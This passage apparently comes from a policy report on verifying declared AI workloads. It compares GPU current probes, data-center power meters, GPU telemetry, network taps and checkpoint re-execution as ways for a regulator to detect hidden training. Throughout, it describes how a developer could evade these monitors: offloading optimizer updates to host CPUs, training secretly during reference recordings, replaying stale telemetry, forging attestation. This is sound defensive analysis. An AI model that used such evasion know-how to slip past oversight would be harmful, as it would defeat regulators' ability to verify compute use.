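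The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, when the current drops briefly because the work depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. Offloading removes the update from the GPU, which is a problem for a regulator concerned about the host. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four ways of disguising training, such as mixing it with inference, but none moved the optimizer to the CPU.

How an offloaded run would look in the recording depends on the program. If the GPU waits for the host, its current should drop for a second or more at each step, which might be even easier to spot. But if the CPU's update overlaps with the GPU's next step, the recording would show the forward and backward passes with no update between them. These passes still differ from inference, but nobody has published a test of whether a detector would recognize them.

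In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tried a different kind of detector that needs no examples of cheating. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200, including periods when it was idle or running inference. He then trained a statistical model on this declared work to flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways.

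Kimpson also ran the detector continuously, with short periods of training hidden among inference. It detected all 188 of them, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. In 47 of the 188 cases, the alarm was already on when the training began, which makes the result slightly weaker.

This approach should handle offloading better, because a GPU running backward passes would probably not resemble one that is idle or serving users. But the regulator must first record the declared work on the developer's own GPU, and the developer could secretly train during the recording. When Kimpson added 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the detector missed one kind of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and later test the detector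 with training they run themselves.

The tests used a model with 168 million parameters. Kimpson counted a window as training only if it contained a complete optimizer step. In the 41-billion-parameter example, steps are about 14 seconds apart, so most five-second windows would contain no update. A detector for large models would need longer windows or new tests.

Neither study measured the host. The probe was on the GPU's own power cable, and in Kimpson's setup it missed even the current that the GPU drew through its PCIe slot. His detector also flagged a run that discarded every update. A verifier can therefore tell from the current that a GPU is training, but not which updates a CPU kept.

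### A meter for the whole building

A meter on the data center's main supply would include the power its host CPUs use. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the regular rise and fall in power as thousands of GPUs alternate between calculating and exchanging results. Their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs using a meter that takes two readings a second, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. A developer could hide a run by varying the amount of work in each step, but in small tests this took 93 to 267 percent more computation to train the model equally well.

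These results come from simulated power data in which power use outside the AI workload is constant, so they don't show whether the meter could detect extra work on the CPUs. Detection would probably be difficult, because eight B200 GPUs can draw up to 9,600 watts, compared with several hundred for two server CPUs, and the CPUs' update lasts about a second. The method also searches for cycles that repeat between 0.3 and 1.7 times a second. A run with 14-second steps repeats only about 0.07 times a second, so the regulator would have to extend the search to slower cycles.

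### The GPU's own readings

NVIDIA GPUs already report temperature, power draw, memory use and other readings. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine of these readings once a second from nine GPU models. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent when someone with inside knowledge of an earlier version disguised the training in a way new to the classifier.

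Two of the nine readings measure PCIe traffic in each direction, so they are the most direct evidence of offloading among these methods. In the 41-billion-parameter example, each GPU would send and receive 10.25 GB per step, thousands of times as much as the training text. A regulator who found that much traffic in a run with no declared offloading would have good reason to ask about it. The readings would measure how much data the host received, but not what the host did with it.

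Rahman and Tajdari did not list offloading among the six groups of evasion techniques they tested. A developer might also disguise the traffic as something legitimate, such as frequent checkpoints.

The larger problem is that software on the host normally collects the readings, and a dishonest developer could replace them with old ones from an approved job. Rahman and Tajdari therefore require a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, a signed connection to the verifier, and secure boot for the monitoring software. An attested host could provide much of this, but then the regulator would again have to trust the host. The alternative is for the GPU's firmware to sign the readings.

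*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores what a verifier could learn when both the host and the GPU are untrusted. The method estimates how busy the GPU is from changes in calculation times and memory delays. It would not detect arithmetic on a CPU.

### Encryption gets in the way of monitoring

Joint attestation relies on encryption to prevent the operator from reading the data, and the same encryption can prevent the regulator's monitors from reading it. A tap on an encrypted connection can record how much data passes and when, but it can't reveal whether the data contains gradients, user requests or a stolen model.

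Cankaya and colleagues place their gateway behind the point where the data center decrypts outside traffic. If the traffic stays encrypted inside, the gateway hashes the encrypted version. The developer stores the key for each connection and discloses it to the secure facility only after the connection closes, which limits disclosure to old traffic. But a developer who can choose the keys could hide a message in them, so the two sides might have to generate the keys together.

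For a tap between CVMs, the approved software would also have to save keys that it normally destroys. Anyone who stole these keys could read all the recorded traffic, so the regulator's review would need to cover how the software stores the keys.

Confidential modes interfere with other monitors too. Petrie and Aarne want a guarded network card to check the GPU's work by reading its memory, but they note that NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks outside devices from reading it. They think NVIDIA may have to change this anyway to make confidential training across many servers efficient. The mode also disables NVIDIA's profiling tools, whose counters an interlock could use to tally operations. Rahman and Tajdari's readings come from a simpler interface, so a regulator should test whether they remain available and accurate in confidential mode.

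Measurements of electrical current do not require reading any data, so encryption would not block them. Confidential mode might still change them, because it alters how long the GPU waits for the CPU. Kimpson found that a detector trained on a few minutes of one inference run wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. An inspector should therefore record reference measurements in the same mode the developer will use.

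### Using confidential mode only for spot checks

One way to avoid these conflicts is to leave confidential mode off in the main cluster and use it only to repeat a sample of the work. The main cluster would run at full speed, and taps could read its internal traffic. Cankaya and colleagues refer to proposals for a facility where the developer repeats the selected computations under attestation.

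A repeated training run would cover the host's arithmetic without any trust in the original host. Suppose the 41-billion-parameter run lasts 90 days, with 14-second steps, and the developer saves the full training state every 1,000 steps:

1. For each checkpoint, the developer sends a hash to the regulator immediately, so it cannot change the checkpoint later.
2. After the run, the regulator picks an interval between two checkpoints.
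3. An attested server loads the first checkpoint and repeats the 1,000 steps with the declared code and data, including the optimizer updates.
4. The regulator compares the result with the hash of the second checkpoint.

If the original host mixed in gradients from an undeclared run, the result will not match, whether a CPU or a GPU applied the update.

The run would produce about 555 checkpoints of 492 GB each, a manageable 273 TB in total. Repeating the work is more demanding. At the protected speed of 15.8 seconds per step, repeating one interval between checkpoints takes about 4.4 hours, and repeating 100 would occupy an eight-GPU server for 18 days. The regulator would then have an 18 percent chance of catching a single false interval, or a 63 percent chance of catching at least one if five were false.

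The comparison also requires exact repeatability. Cankaya and colleagues report that inference can be repeated exactly with the same hardware, software and batch size, but training across many GPUs may be harder to control. If the regulator has to accept small differences, the developer could hide small changes within them. Someone would still have to read the declared code, because rerunning it would reproduce any trick it contains.

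### Comparing the designs

| Design | What the verifier must trust | Can it be added to existing servers? | What it can show about host computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested CPU and GPUs | The chipmakers, their firmware and the reviewed software | Only those with the right CPUs and GPUs | Which software ran, and its log of the host's work |
| Interlock on each accelerator | The guarantee processor and its enclosure | Possibly, with new hardware beside the accelerator | Everything the host sends to the GPU |
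| Guarded network card | The card and the seal on the server | Yes, with help from the data center's operator | Data exchanged with other servers |
| Fingerprinting at the gateway | The verifier's own devices and the building's isolation | Yes, but no working device exists yet | Results that leave the building |
| Current probe on a GPU | The probe and the reference recording | Yes | Almost nothing |
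| Power meter for the building | The meter | Yes | Total power use, including the host's |
| GPU telemetry | The hardware and software that collect the readings | Yes, if the readings can be made secure | The amount of data exchanged with the GPU |
| Attested CPU and GPUs, with a gateway and repeated samples | The attestation, or the gateway and the repeated samples | Partly | The software's log, with some of the host's results checked independently |

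Attestation provides by far the most detail about the host, but a forged report can make all of it worthless. The external monitors provide less detail, but most require much less trust in the developer's hardware. For AI chips, Baker and colleagues similarly expect built-in features to allow the most precise checks eventually, and external devices to be the best way to make existing hardware verifiable.

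Petrie and colleagues expect early systems to combine existing confidential computing features, which would cover the software, with a custom network card guarding each server or small group of servers. Seals and cameras would protect the hardware. The card would compensate for some of the CPU's weaknesses, and the CPU would supply evidence about the PCIe traffic that the card misses.

Combining checks adds protection only if one attack cannot defeat them all. Suppose a developer forges a CPU quote and uses the GPUs for a secret training run. If the developer declared inference, current probes could expose the training. If it declared a different training run, the current might look normal, but the developer would also need genuine checkpoints from the declared run in case the regulator repeated part of it. Producing those checkpoints would take about as much GPU time as an honest run, so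 the secret run would have to use whatever capacity was left, including idle time on the host CPUs.
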